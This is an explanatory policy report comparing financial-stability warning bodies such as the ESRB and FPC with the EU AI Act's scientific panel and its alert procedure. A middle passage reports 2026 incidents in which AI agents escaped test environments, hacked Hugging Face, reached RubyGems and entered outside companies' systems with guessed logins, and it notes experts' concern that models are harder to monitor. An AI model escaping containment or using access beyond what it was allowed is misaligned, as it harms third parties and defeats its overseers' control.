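# Expert Bodies That Can Trigger Regulatory Action on Dangerous AI Models: Lessons from Financial-Stability Boards

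## Financial crises and the bodies set up to warn of them

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set up official committees to monitor the financial system as a whole and issue formal warnings when risks build up. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) works internationally, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the United States, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in the European Union and the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) in the United Kingdom. The EU has since given a similar role to a panel of scientists who monitor general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

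All five are trigger bodies, meaning expert or official bodies whose formal statements start, or ought to start, action by an authority with legal powers. The trigger body looks for danger and puts its findings on record. The authority, which can write rules or open an investigation, then has to decide what to do. In finance, some of the same people sit on both.

### Watching the banks and missing the system

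Before 2008, financial supervisors mostly examined individual firms. They checked whether a bank held enough capital to absorb its losses and could raise the cash to repay its lenders if they wanted their money back. This approach, called micro-prudential supervision, rests on an easily overlooked assumption that the system is sound if every firm is sound.

That assumption failed most expensively in the US mortgage market. The de Larosière Group, eight experts whom the European Commission asked in late 2008 how to repair financial supervision, reported that subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) grew from $180 billion in 2001 to $625 billion in 2005. Lenders sold these loans on, banks bundled them into securities, and rating agencies gave the safest-looking slices their top grade. Lenders who knew they would pass on the whole risk of default had no incentive to check whether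 borrowers could pay. Nobody could verify that the risk was spread as thinly across investors as it appeared to be, and some European banks had built up very large exposures, often in separate entities that they kept off their balance sheets.

Someone checking one bank at a time could have found nothing wrong at any of them. The original lender had sold its risky loans, and the buyer held securities with excellent ratings.

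Supervisors had a similar blind spot about funding. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, which is profitable but somewhat risky. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) points out that this mismatch can look small at each institution and still be large across the system, because firms lend to one another in chains. Suppose one firm borrows overnight and lends to a second for three months, the second lends to a third for a year, and the third lends for five years. Each firm's supervisor sees a gap that a prudent firm might manage. But the chain as a whole funds five-year loans with overnight money, so it is in trouble as soon as the overnight lender wants to be repaid.

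The de Larosière Group concluded that supervisors had paid too much attention to individual firms and too little to sectors and markets as a whole. It also found plain failures in the supervision of particular banks, including Northern Rock in Britain and IKB in Germany, and thought that American supervisors should have spotted the decline in mortgage lending standards. A committee that watches the whole system does not fix bad supervision of a single bank. It may also miss the danger, as the International Monetary Fund studied whole economies and still gave few clear warnings. Even if it sees the danger, nobody may react. Bennett and colleagues conclude from the years before the crisis that warnings alone are not always enough.

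The reformers therefore had two gaps to close, both described in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the founding law of the ESRB. Responsibility for macro-prudential analysis, the study of risk across the whole financial system, was split among different authorities, and no mechanism ensured that warnings led to action.

### The four financial bodies

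The first of these bodies was the FSB, which the leaders of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, launched in April 2009. It succeeded the Financial Stability Forum, which G7 finance ministers and central bank governors had founded in 1999 (FSB, 2018). Senior officials from finance ministries, central banks and regulators sit on the FSB with representatives of international institutions such as the IMF and the World Bank, and they decide by consensus. Their decisions can start a round of national rule-making, because members commit to put agreed standards into effect at home and to undergo peer review. Courts cannot enforce these commitments, because the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), under its final provisions, creates no legal rights or obligations.

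The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) reports the view of some observers that gaps and silos between the federal financial regulators had kept them from responding as the danger grew. FSOC brings those regulators together. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal agencies and an independent insurance expert. Five more members have no vote. FSOC can recommend that an agency or Congress act, but it cannot require either to do so. It has a stronger power over financial firms that are not banks. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary's, it can place such a firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Congress was responding to trouble at three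 nonbank firms, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, that had deepened the crisis.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) grew out of the de Larosière Group's report of February 2009. The Group wanted a risk council built around the European Central Bank (ECB) that could issue warnings, with "mandatory follow up" by the authorities concerned. The EU's legislators adopted the founding regulation in November 2010, and the board began work in January 2011. It now has 78 member institutions and 37 votes, according to the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024). Governors of national central banks hold most of the votes, and the President of the ECB chairs the board. The ESRB can send warnings and recommendations to the EU as a whole, to member states and to supervisors, but it cannot order any of them to act. In its review *The mission and organisation of the European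 Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)* (2014), the European Commission explained that the board needed a well-known and credible chair because it relied on moral suasion and peer pressure.

The British committee, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), has the most direct powers. An interim FPC started work in 2011 and Parliament made it statutory in 2013, after bank bailouts had persuaded policymakers that supervising individual banks was not enough. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* lists thirteen members: six from the Bank, five from outside, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and a Treasury official without a vote. The FPC can give binding directions to the FCA and to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, but only with tools that Parliament has approved for the purpose, such as limits on mortgage lending.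 On other matters it makes recommendations, which the two regulators must follow unless they explain why not.

### Warnings, recommendations and designations

In the legal sense, a warning is a formal statement that a serious risk exists, and it does not prescribe a remedy. The European Systemic Risk Board issued its first warnings in September 2016 to eight countries with risks in their housing markets. A recommendation also proposes a specific remedy to a named authority.

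ESRB warnings and recommendations carry different legal duties. An authority that receives a recommendation must either act on it or justify not doing so, a duty known as "act or explain" ("comply or explain" in Britain). A warning on its own proposes no remedy, so the authority has nothing specific to comply with.

A designation places a named firm or model under stricter rules. The standard example is FSOC's power to designate nonbank firms. FSOC's decision changes the firm's legal position without any further consent from the regulator, so designation is the most forceful of these instruments for the company concerned and the one it has most reason to fight. By contrast, the FPC's recommendations to the PRA and the FCA may cover any part of their work but may not single out a particular firm.

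### Two meanings of systemic risk

The phrase "systemic risk" occurs in both financial law and AI law, and it does not mean the same thing in the two.

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm or market disrupts the financial system and harms the wider economy. Legal definitions vary a little. In 2010 the European Parliament and Council defined it as a risk of disruption that could seriously damage the EU's internal market and the real economy. Under the current wording, as summarised by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, damage to the economy of a single member state can be enough. British law refers to the stability of the UK financial system or a significant part of it. Each definition concerns danger to the system itself, and connections between firms cause much of the harm.

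The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and has significant effects across the EU market. Those effects may be on public health, safety or fundamental rights, and they don't have to spread from one company to another. If a model gave terrorists real help in building a biological weapon, the risk could be systemic in this sense even if no other AI developer were affected.

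The meaning of "systemic" determines what a trigger body has to measure. In 2009 the IMF, the FSB and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, proposed three main criteria for judging whether a financial institution is systemically important: its size, how easily others could replace its services, and how closely it is connected to the rest of the system. All three concern how far a failure would spread, and none directly measures what an AI model can do.

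### The scientific panel and the AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. From 2 August 2026 the EU could demand access to the most advanced of these models. Days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. According to the European Commission, they serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia. The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned notice that it suspects a model of posing a Union-level risk or of meeting the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel is still very new and held only its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November 2026. It had also held a special meeting on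 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models.

| Body | Members | Instrument | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Finance ministries, central banks, regulators, international institutions | Agreed standards and policy recommendations | Its own member jurisdictions | None; members commit to implement and undergo peer review |
| FSOC | Treasury Secretary, eight agency heads, one insurance expert; five non-voting members | Recommendation; designation | Agencies or Congress; a named nonbank firm or payment system | Recommendations do not bind; designations do |
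| ESRB | Central banks, supervisors, European Commission, a few outside scientists | Warning; recommendation | The EU, member states, European and national supervisors | Not binding; act or explain for recommendations |
| FPC | Six Bank of England officials, five outsiders, head of the FCA; one non-voting Treasury official | Recommendation; direction | PRA and FCA; recommendations also to other bodies | Comply or explain for PRA and FCA; directions bind |
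| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Qualified alert | AI Office | Not binding; the AI Office decides whether to use its powers |

### From information to action

Although trigger bodies differ legally, they work through the same five steps. The body receives information, its members judge the danger, they issue a formal statement, an authority with legal powers responds, and somebody acts.

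A British case from 2014 shows fairly clearly how information about a risk can lead to regulatory action. Bank of England staff regularly brief the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) on risks from household debt. In June 2014, the committee judged that it should limit the share of very large mortgages, and it formally recommended that lenders make no more than 15% of their new home loans at 4.5 times the borrower's income or above. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) each published how they would carry this out. The PRA then made rules and the FCA issued guidance, as Bennett and colleagues describe.

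A warning system can fail at any stage, and strength at one stage does not make up for failure at another. The de Larosière Group found that before the 2008 crisis, supervisors often lacked the relevant information on borrowing across the financial system, received it too late or did not insist on getting it. A comply-or-explain duty would have been of little use to people who had not seen the figures. Good data and sound judgement may also achieve nothing if the authority that receives the warning is free to ignore it.

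The bodies differ most in how much the people who judge risks overlap with the people who must act on them. The officials on the FSB also run the ministries and agencies that must carry out its policies, which the FSB presents as an advantage because the people who agree on a policy have the authority to implement it. The overlap is even closer in London, where the head of the FCA votes on recommendations that the FCA must then answer, and the Bank's Deputy Governor for Prudential Regulation votes on those that the PRA must answer. This presumably makes flat refusals rare, but it may also make officials slow to announce a danger that their own agencies let grow. The ESRB's reviewers do speak of an "inaction bias" that majority voting and the act-or-explain duty should counteract.

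The EU's scientific panel is at the far end of this scale. Its members have less reason to protect an agency's record, but they do not run the AI Office, which receives their alerts and decides what happens next.

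## How the EU's scientific panel can raise an alert about an AI model

Article 90 of the AI Act allows the scientific panel to send alerts, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. One or more members draft an alert, at least 31 of the 60 experts have to vote for it, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. However, the AI Office has several ways to delay the decision or do nothing.

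### Two grounds for an alert

The panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect one of two things, according to the text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 90* page. Either a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for belonging to the Act's stricter class, models with systemic risk. (The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than a set amount of computation.)

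In an alert about risk, the panel claims that a model is dangerous. If panel members found that a widely used model could guide an amateur through an attack on hospital computers, for example, they could send an alert before anyone attempted such an attack. An alert about Article 51 concerns a model's legal status and needs no evidence of harm. It would suit a case in which a developer had released a very capable model and the Commission had not yet noticed that the stricter rules should cover it.

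"Reason to suspect" is a fairly low bar, since the panel does not have to prove anything. The alert must still describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons and include a point of contact at the company that provides the model. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information its members gathered themselves.

An alert must also be about a specific model, which is the harder requirement to meet. Experts may worry that AI companies in general have poor security, or that next year's models will be harder to control, but neither concern is about an identified model that poses a concrete risk today. The panel would have to raise such concerns as ordinary advice, which doesn't oblige the AI Office to decide anything by a deadline.

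### From a draft to 31 votes

For most of the panel's work, the Commission consults the chair and appoints a member to lead the task (the rapporteur) and two contributors. Alerts are an exception because, under Article 7 of the implementing regulation, members may decide at any time to prepare one on their own initiative. The Commission therefore cannot keep a subject off the panel's agenda by declining to assign it.

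If at least three members want more evidence, they can ask for a hearing with outside parties, and the chair may then have the panel's secretariat organise one. The Commission has to publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing is a poor way to investigate a danger that the experts would rather not make public.

The panel then votes on the alert. Article 18 of the regulation requires "at least a simple majority of the members" of the panel, so with 60 members an alert needs 31 votes, however many experts take part. Abstaining or forgetting to vote therefore has the same effect as voting no. If only 45 members vote, 69% of them must agree, whereas a simple majority of votes cast would require only 23 votes.

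| Members voting | Yes votes needed | Share of those voting | Yes votes needed if only votes cast counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 | 52% | 31 |
| 50 | 31 | 62% | 26 |
| 45 | 31 | 69% | 23 |
| 40 | 31 | 78% | 21 |
| 35 | 31 | 89% | 18 |

If 30 or fewer members take part, even a unanimous vote fails. Turnout could easily become a problem because the members have other jobs. The regulation's preamble justifies the threshold by citing the possible consequences of an alert for the company concerned.

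A silence procedure may offer a way round the turnout problem. Article 8 of the regulation requires the panel to adopt rules of procedure that cover voting, "including through silence procedure". In such a procedure, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and members who do not object in time count as agreeing. If the panel could use this for an alert, and 45 members replied while 15 stayed silent, the 15 would count in favour and only 16 explicit yes votes would be needed to reach 31. Diplomats often use a stricter version in which a single objection ends the procedure, so one unhappy member could force an ordinary vote.

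It is unclear which version the panel will use, or whether silence can count as consent to an alert. The rules of procedure must be public, but the European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no such rules, and its account of the panel's 23 November meeting does not report that members adopted any. The Advisory Forum, a separate body that gives the Commission broader advice on the Act, adopted its rules on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

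The AI Office, which receives the alerts, also has a say in these rules and so can help decide how hard alerts are to send. The panel adopts the rules by a majority of its members, but on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office runs that secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

### Two weeks at the AI Office

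The panel sends an alert through a secure online channel that the AI Office must provide. The channel must also allow alerts to be corrected, changed, withdrawn or closed, which is sensible because an alert may rest on early evidence.

Under Article 19 of the regulation, the AI Office then evaluates the alert and decides whether to launch any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It has two weeks from the day it receives a complete alert. It can ask for additional information at any time before deciding, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives.

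This can extend the deadline considerably. If the AI Office asks a question on the tenth day and the expert who drafted the alert takes three weeks to reply, the Office then has another two weeks, and the decision may come 45 days after the panel sent its alert. Article 19 sets no limit on the number of such requests. It also has the AI Office send them to "the requesting member", although the panel as a whole issues the alert, so one member who is slow to reply could delay an alert that 31 colleagues had approved. The drafters probably copied the phrase from the rules on the panel's requests for company data, which one member does submit.

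If the AI Office decides not to launch any measure, it closes the alert, and Article 19 does not require it to explain why. The omission looks deliberate, or at least careless, because the European Commission required reasons elsewhere in the same regulation. The AI Office must state its reasons when it turns down a national authority's request for help from the panel and when it refuses the panel's requests for company data. EU institutions have a general duty under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to give reasons for their decisions, and a panel member might rely on it to demand an explanation, but a specific duty with a deadline would be much easier to use.

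National governments may not hear of a closed alert either. The AI Office must inform the AI Board, where member states sit, before it launches a measure, but it has no such duty if it decides not to launch one. The panel cannot appeal, though it could presumably vote on a new alert with better evidence, since neither text forbids it.

When the AI Office acts, the secretariat consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures.

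### What can happen to the provider

An alert from the panel can put a reasoned suspicion on file and require the AI Office to decide whether to act on it, but it gives the Office no new powers. The Commission can already request information or evaluate a model without hearing from the panel, and it did so in August 2026. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after an alert, so it can choose whether to take each later step.

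The Commission's mildest step is to request documents and information under Article 91. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, including in response to an alert about a Union-level risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation.

Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk to raise an alert, but the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office can also open a dialogue with the provider, and if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

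An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The model's provider then has to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Providers also risk fines for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, giving false information or refusing access for an evaluation. The 7% maximum reported in *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story in Dunya News, applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring. Stan gave the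 correct figure of 3% for general-purpose models.

### The summer incidents

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Office could not yet enforce the rules the panel was meant to help with. Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act from August 2025, but the Commission could investigate them, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

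Fortune (2026) reported that, as enforcement began, the Commission named loss of control among the systemic risks that the rules cover, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Days earlier, news had broken that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, had escaped its testing environment at OpenAI. The agent, which ran on two OpenAI models, had hacked Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this an unprecedented security incident.

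In a later case, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had found information online and guessed login details, which it treated as allowed in the test.

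An earlier incident is perhaps more troubling for a system that depends on companies' reports. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the incident report the Act required. Experts who learn of incidents mainly from companies cannot send an alert about one that a company does not disclose.

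The Commission's first response, which did not depend on the panel, was to send requests for information in late August to more than 30 AI companies, some of them Chinese. It asked how they protect their models against security threats, whether they let outsiders test them, and how they monitor models after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had also volunteered documents about the summer incidents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. The same day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President in charge of technology, confirmed in Dublin that requests had gone out but did not name the companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

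### The panel's part in the response

Virkkunen had attended the panel's special meeting on 9 October, five days earlier. Members discussed the incidents, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. The experts told Virkkunen that leading labs were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate, and that many incidents might go unreported. They also warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their designers' objectives. These points come from the Euronews report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

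These warnings are serious, but they would fit poorly as qualified alerts because they are about how an industry behaves, and an alert has to concern a model. The OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face would have been a much better candidate. People could identify the models, the harm was concrete, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

The panel took a less formal route. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after the October meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every time a model had breached containment, state whether each breach affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. These questions closely match a further round of requests that Uuk described on 24 November,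 so the panel's contribution probably went into that round. The Commission was also asking about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a subject of the October meeting.

Helping to write the AI Office's questions gives the panel influence. Companies risk a fine if they don't comply with a request under the Act, and a good question from someone who has spent years testing models may get more information from them than a general one. But the AI Office decides whether to ask the panel's questions, and it doesn't have to act on the answers.

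On 23 November the panel was still deciding what to work on. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics. The members spent the afternoon defining the scope of their initial work on model evaluations and on several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

Critics wanted the Commission to enforce the AI Act faster. In early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has argued that information requests are a necessary first step but cannot enforce the Act alone. In November, an open letter to EU leaders, organised by three civil-society groups and supported by two members of the European Parliament, urged the Commission to move on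 from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their own models, because the Act's strictest duties depend on what providers declare.

### Models that escape from testing

Before the Commission can go much further with the summer incidents, it has to address whether the Act covers them. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped during tests, before the companies had placed them on the EU market.

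Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks legislators never imagined agents that break out of a test, and that it is a stretch to treat an escape as putting a model into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less categorical but sees the same difficulty. The Act is product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. A company whose agent hacks a stranger's computer during a test has done neither in any ordinary sense.

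The Commission has given two answers that are not fully consistent. It told Soares that providers of advanced models have duties for each model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would include testing. An unnamed Commission official, however, told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

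The official's version makes practical sense. It made no difference to Hugging Face's European customers that the agent that attacked the platform was still in testing. It would also be odd for a company to have strong duties to the public for a finished product but none for an unfinished one that had escaped. But Scannell's argument is about the wording of the exemption, which the virus comparison doesn't address. A court could agree that the gap is dangerous and still find that legislators have to close it.

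The Commission's strongest powers also suit these cases badly, whoever is right about the exemption. A regulator can recall a model that customers are using, but there is little to recall if the company never released it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab points out that a provider can also reply that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit would rather see regulators check whether companies keep the promises they made in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. Regulators might also require a company to disconnect a model from the internet until the company has solved its safety problems.

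Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act for the European Parliament, believes the Commission already has the legal powers and the AI Office mainly needs political backing, money and expertise. But he described the power to restrict or recall models as applying to dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open what the AI Office could do about dangerous models that haven't been placed on that market.

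The dispute also affects alerts. Article 90 does not require that a model be on the market, so the panel could probably vote for an alert about a model still in testing, but the provider could then argue that the AI Office had no authority to follow it up. The panel might well want to act at this stage, since the most capable models are often tested for some time before anyone outside the company can use them.

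### No public sign of an alert so far

The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's account of the 23 November meeting mentions alerts as part of the panel's job and describes its contribution to the information requests, but reports no alert. The Commission's page on the panel and Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, which covers the follow-up to the incidents in some detail, do not report one either.

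The panel could have issued an alert that was never published. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would disclose trade secrets or similar information. It does not list alerts among the things that must be public, and all panel members have signed declarations of confidentiality. Still, the panel has very likely issued no alerts. In November it was still deciding what its first work would cover, and an alert about the summer incidents would have achieved little because the AI Office was already investigating them.

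The alert procedure would matter far more if the experts suspected that a model was dangerous but the AI Office had chosen not to act on it. No such disagreement has become public.

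## Warnings that oblige authorities to answer

The AI Office can close an alert without explaining why. In finance, the act-or-explain duty makes it harder for authorities to stay silent, but it covers only the recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), not its warnings. Governments have often replied to the warnings in writing anyway.

### When the ESRB may warn and when it may recommend

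The ESRB's founding law, last amended in 2025, requires the board to issue a warning when it identifies a significant risk to the stability of the EU's financial system. When the board thinks it appropriate, it also recommends a remedy, which may be a new law. The founding law does not define "significant" or set a standard of proof, so the board's members decide when the evidence is strong enough.

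The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can address warnings to the EU as a whole, member states, the three European supervisory authorities (for banks, insurers and markets), national supervisors, the European Central Bank (ECB) in its role as a bank supervisor, and the authorities responsible for winding up failing banks. It can also send the European Commission recommendations about EU legislation. It cannot send warnings directly to banks or software companies, and reaches firms only through the public authorities that supervise them.

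Adopting a warning takes fewer votes than publishing one. At least 25 of the ESRB's 37 voting members must normally attend. If exactly 25 attend and nobody abstains, 13 of them can adopt a confidential warning, but publishing it takes 17 votes, as does adopting a recommendation. About a third of the board's voting members can therefore adopt a warning, whereas an AI alert needs the votes of more than half of the whole scientific panel.

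The board decides case by case whether to publish a warning. Before publishing, it must inform the Council, where national governments sit, early enough for the Council to react. It must also tell the addressees, who may publish their own views in response. The board sends even confidential warnings to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the European supervisory authorities.

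| | Warning | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to adopt | Simple majority of voting members present | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| Vote to publish | Two-thirds of votes cast | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| Deadline for a policy response | Not required | Required |
| Addressee's duty | None | Report action or justify inaction |
| If the response falls short | The ESRB monitors the risk and may issue a recommendation | The ESRB informs the addressee, Parliament, Council and supervisory authorities |

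The last row shows the furthest step the ESRB can take. If the ESRB has published the recommendation, the Parliament may also invite its chair to present the finding that an authority failed to comply, and the authority may ask to take part in the discussion. Nobody can fine the authority or overrule it.

### How the ESRB marks an answer

Assessors judge these replies using a handbook from the ESRB (2016). They grade action as fully compliant (1 point), largely compliant (0.75), partially compliant (0.5), materially non-compliant (0.25) or non-compliant (0). They grade inaction as either "sufficiently explained" (1 point) or "insufficiently explained" (0). They grade each part of a recommendation separately, take a weighted average and convert it back into an overall grade. An average of 0.78, for example, counts as largely compliant.

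A good explanation for not acting therefore scores as high as full implementation. In the handbook's worked example, an authority gets 0.5 for partially implementing one measure, 1 for explaining well why it did nothing about a second, and 0.25 for barely starting a third. There is some sense in this, since a recommendation may target a risk that a particular country does not have, and acting on it there would waste effort. But it means that a reader cannot tell from a "fully compliant" grade whether the authority did anything.

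The assessors are staff of the ESRB's member institutions, and where possible the people who drafted a recommendation also grade the replies to it. Assessors cannot assess their own country or institution, and at least two of them assess each addressee. They start from what the authorities report about themselves. An authority facing a grade of partially compliant or worse, or a rejected explanation, can send more information. If it still disagrees with the final report, it can ask to have its objection annexed.

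Publishing the grades adds to peer pressure on authorities, but deadlines can slip. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) on a 2019 recommendation records that the reporting deadline moved from December 2023 to June 2025.

### Eighteen warnings about housing

Most of the ESRB's warnings have been about housing. It examined property markets across Europe three times and warned a different group of countries each time. The dates below come from the ESRB's *Warnings* page and the two compliance reports discussed later.

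| Adopted | Published, with replies | Days between | Countries warned | Countries sent a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2016 | 28 November 2016 | 67 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden, UK | None |
| 27 June 2019 | 23 September 2019 | 88 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden |
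| 2 December 2021 | 11 February 2022 | 71 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

The worry in most of these places was that households had borrowed heavily against homes whose prices might fall. If prices fell, banks could lose money on the loans, and families struggling with their payments would cut other spending, which would hurt the wider economy.

The ESRB sent the 2016 warnings to the responsible ministers and gave them time to reply before it published anything. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Views of the Austrian authorities on the Warning of the ESRB* (2016) bluntly called the warning "not justified" and attributed it to different views on whether Austrian policy was sufficient. Finland received a milder warning. *Warning issued by the European Systemic Risk Board to Finland*, a notice from the Finnish financial supervisor (FIN-FSA),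 reports that the ESRB considered Finland's existing measures appropriate but not necessarily sufficient. The ESRB also proposed that Finland legislate for new tools linked to household income, although a warning is not supposed to prescribe a remedy. In practice, then, the two instruments overlap somewhat.

By 2019 the ESRB had concluded that six of the eight countries still had not done enough, and it sent them recommendations. Austria received one in 2021, five years after its ministry had rejected the warning, and so did Germany, which the ESRB had warned in 2019. The UK, which left the EU in 2020, never received one. In all, eight of the thirteen countries warned in the first two rounds later received a recommendation. The consequence of ignoring a warning is therefore fairly predictable, in that the government may next receive a recommendation, which it would have to answer.

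### What the governments did

The ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023) is the third and final assessment of compliance by the six countries that received recommendations in 2019. Finland, Luxembourg and Sweden were fully compliant, Belgium and the Netherlands largely compliant, and Denmark partially compliant. Governments acted on 13 of the recommendations' 18 parts and did not act on four, and the assessors accepted the explanation for not acting in two of those four cases. The assessors could not assess the remaining part because it depended on a legal change that had not happened.

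In September 2019, the ESRB published a non-binding recommendation that Belgium set legally binding limits on risky mortgages. A month later, the National Bank of Belgium instead issued a non-binding circular with "supervisory expectations" for lenders. It allowed banks to exceed the thresholds for some of their loans, and to go further if they explained why. Large loans relative to the value of the home became clearly less common, though buy-to-let lending still exceeded the central bank's margin in 2021. The assessors decided that Belgium had met the spirit of the recommendation and graded it largely compliant.

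Denmark is the more revealing case because its government did not want to do what the ESRB had asked. Danish household debt stood at 241% of income in 2021, the highest among European countries. The ESRB recommended monitoring mortgages more closely and, if this showed growing risks, tightening limits on borrowing. The Danish authorities did the monitoring but did not tighten the limits.

The Danish authorities at first sent no answer on this point because the country had a caretaker government after the election of November 2022. Given a last chance to explain, they pointed to falling house prices, a lower debt-to-GDP ratio than before the financial crisis, and rules that Denmark had adopted between 2014 and 2018. The assessors rejected all three arguments. Prices had fallen only after the period under review, so the fall could not explain why nobody had acted during it. The rules already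 existed when the ESRB found the risk, and the ESRB would have had no reason to make a recommendation if they had been enough.

The arithmetic for the recommendation on borrowing limits shows how lenient the scheme can be. The substance of the response counted for three-quarters of the mark, and proportionality and reporting for an eighth each. Denmark scored 0.25 for substance, nothing for proportionality and 0.5 for its late reporting:

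0.75 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.25

That gave Denmark's government a grade of "materially non-compliant", one step above the lowest, although it had adopted no new measure. Good marks for bank capital then helped raise the country's overall grade to "partially compliant".

The two countries in the 2021 round received better grades. The ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 2 December 2021* (2024) graded both Austria and Germany fully compliant. Austria had introduced legally binding limits on mortgage borrowers, despite having called the original warning unjustified. Germany, graded five years after its warning, had raised capital requirements but had imposed neither a limit on loans relative to property values nor limits linked to income. The assessors accepted its reasons for both omissions.

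### Whether any of this changes policy

The grades look encouraging, and most of the six countries improved between the second and third assessments. But the grades measure what governments did, and don't show that the ESRB caused those actions or that they worked.

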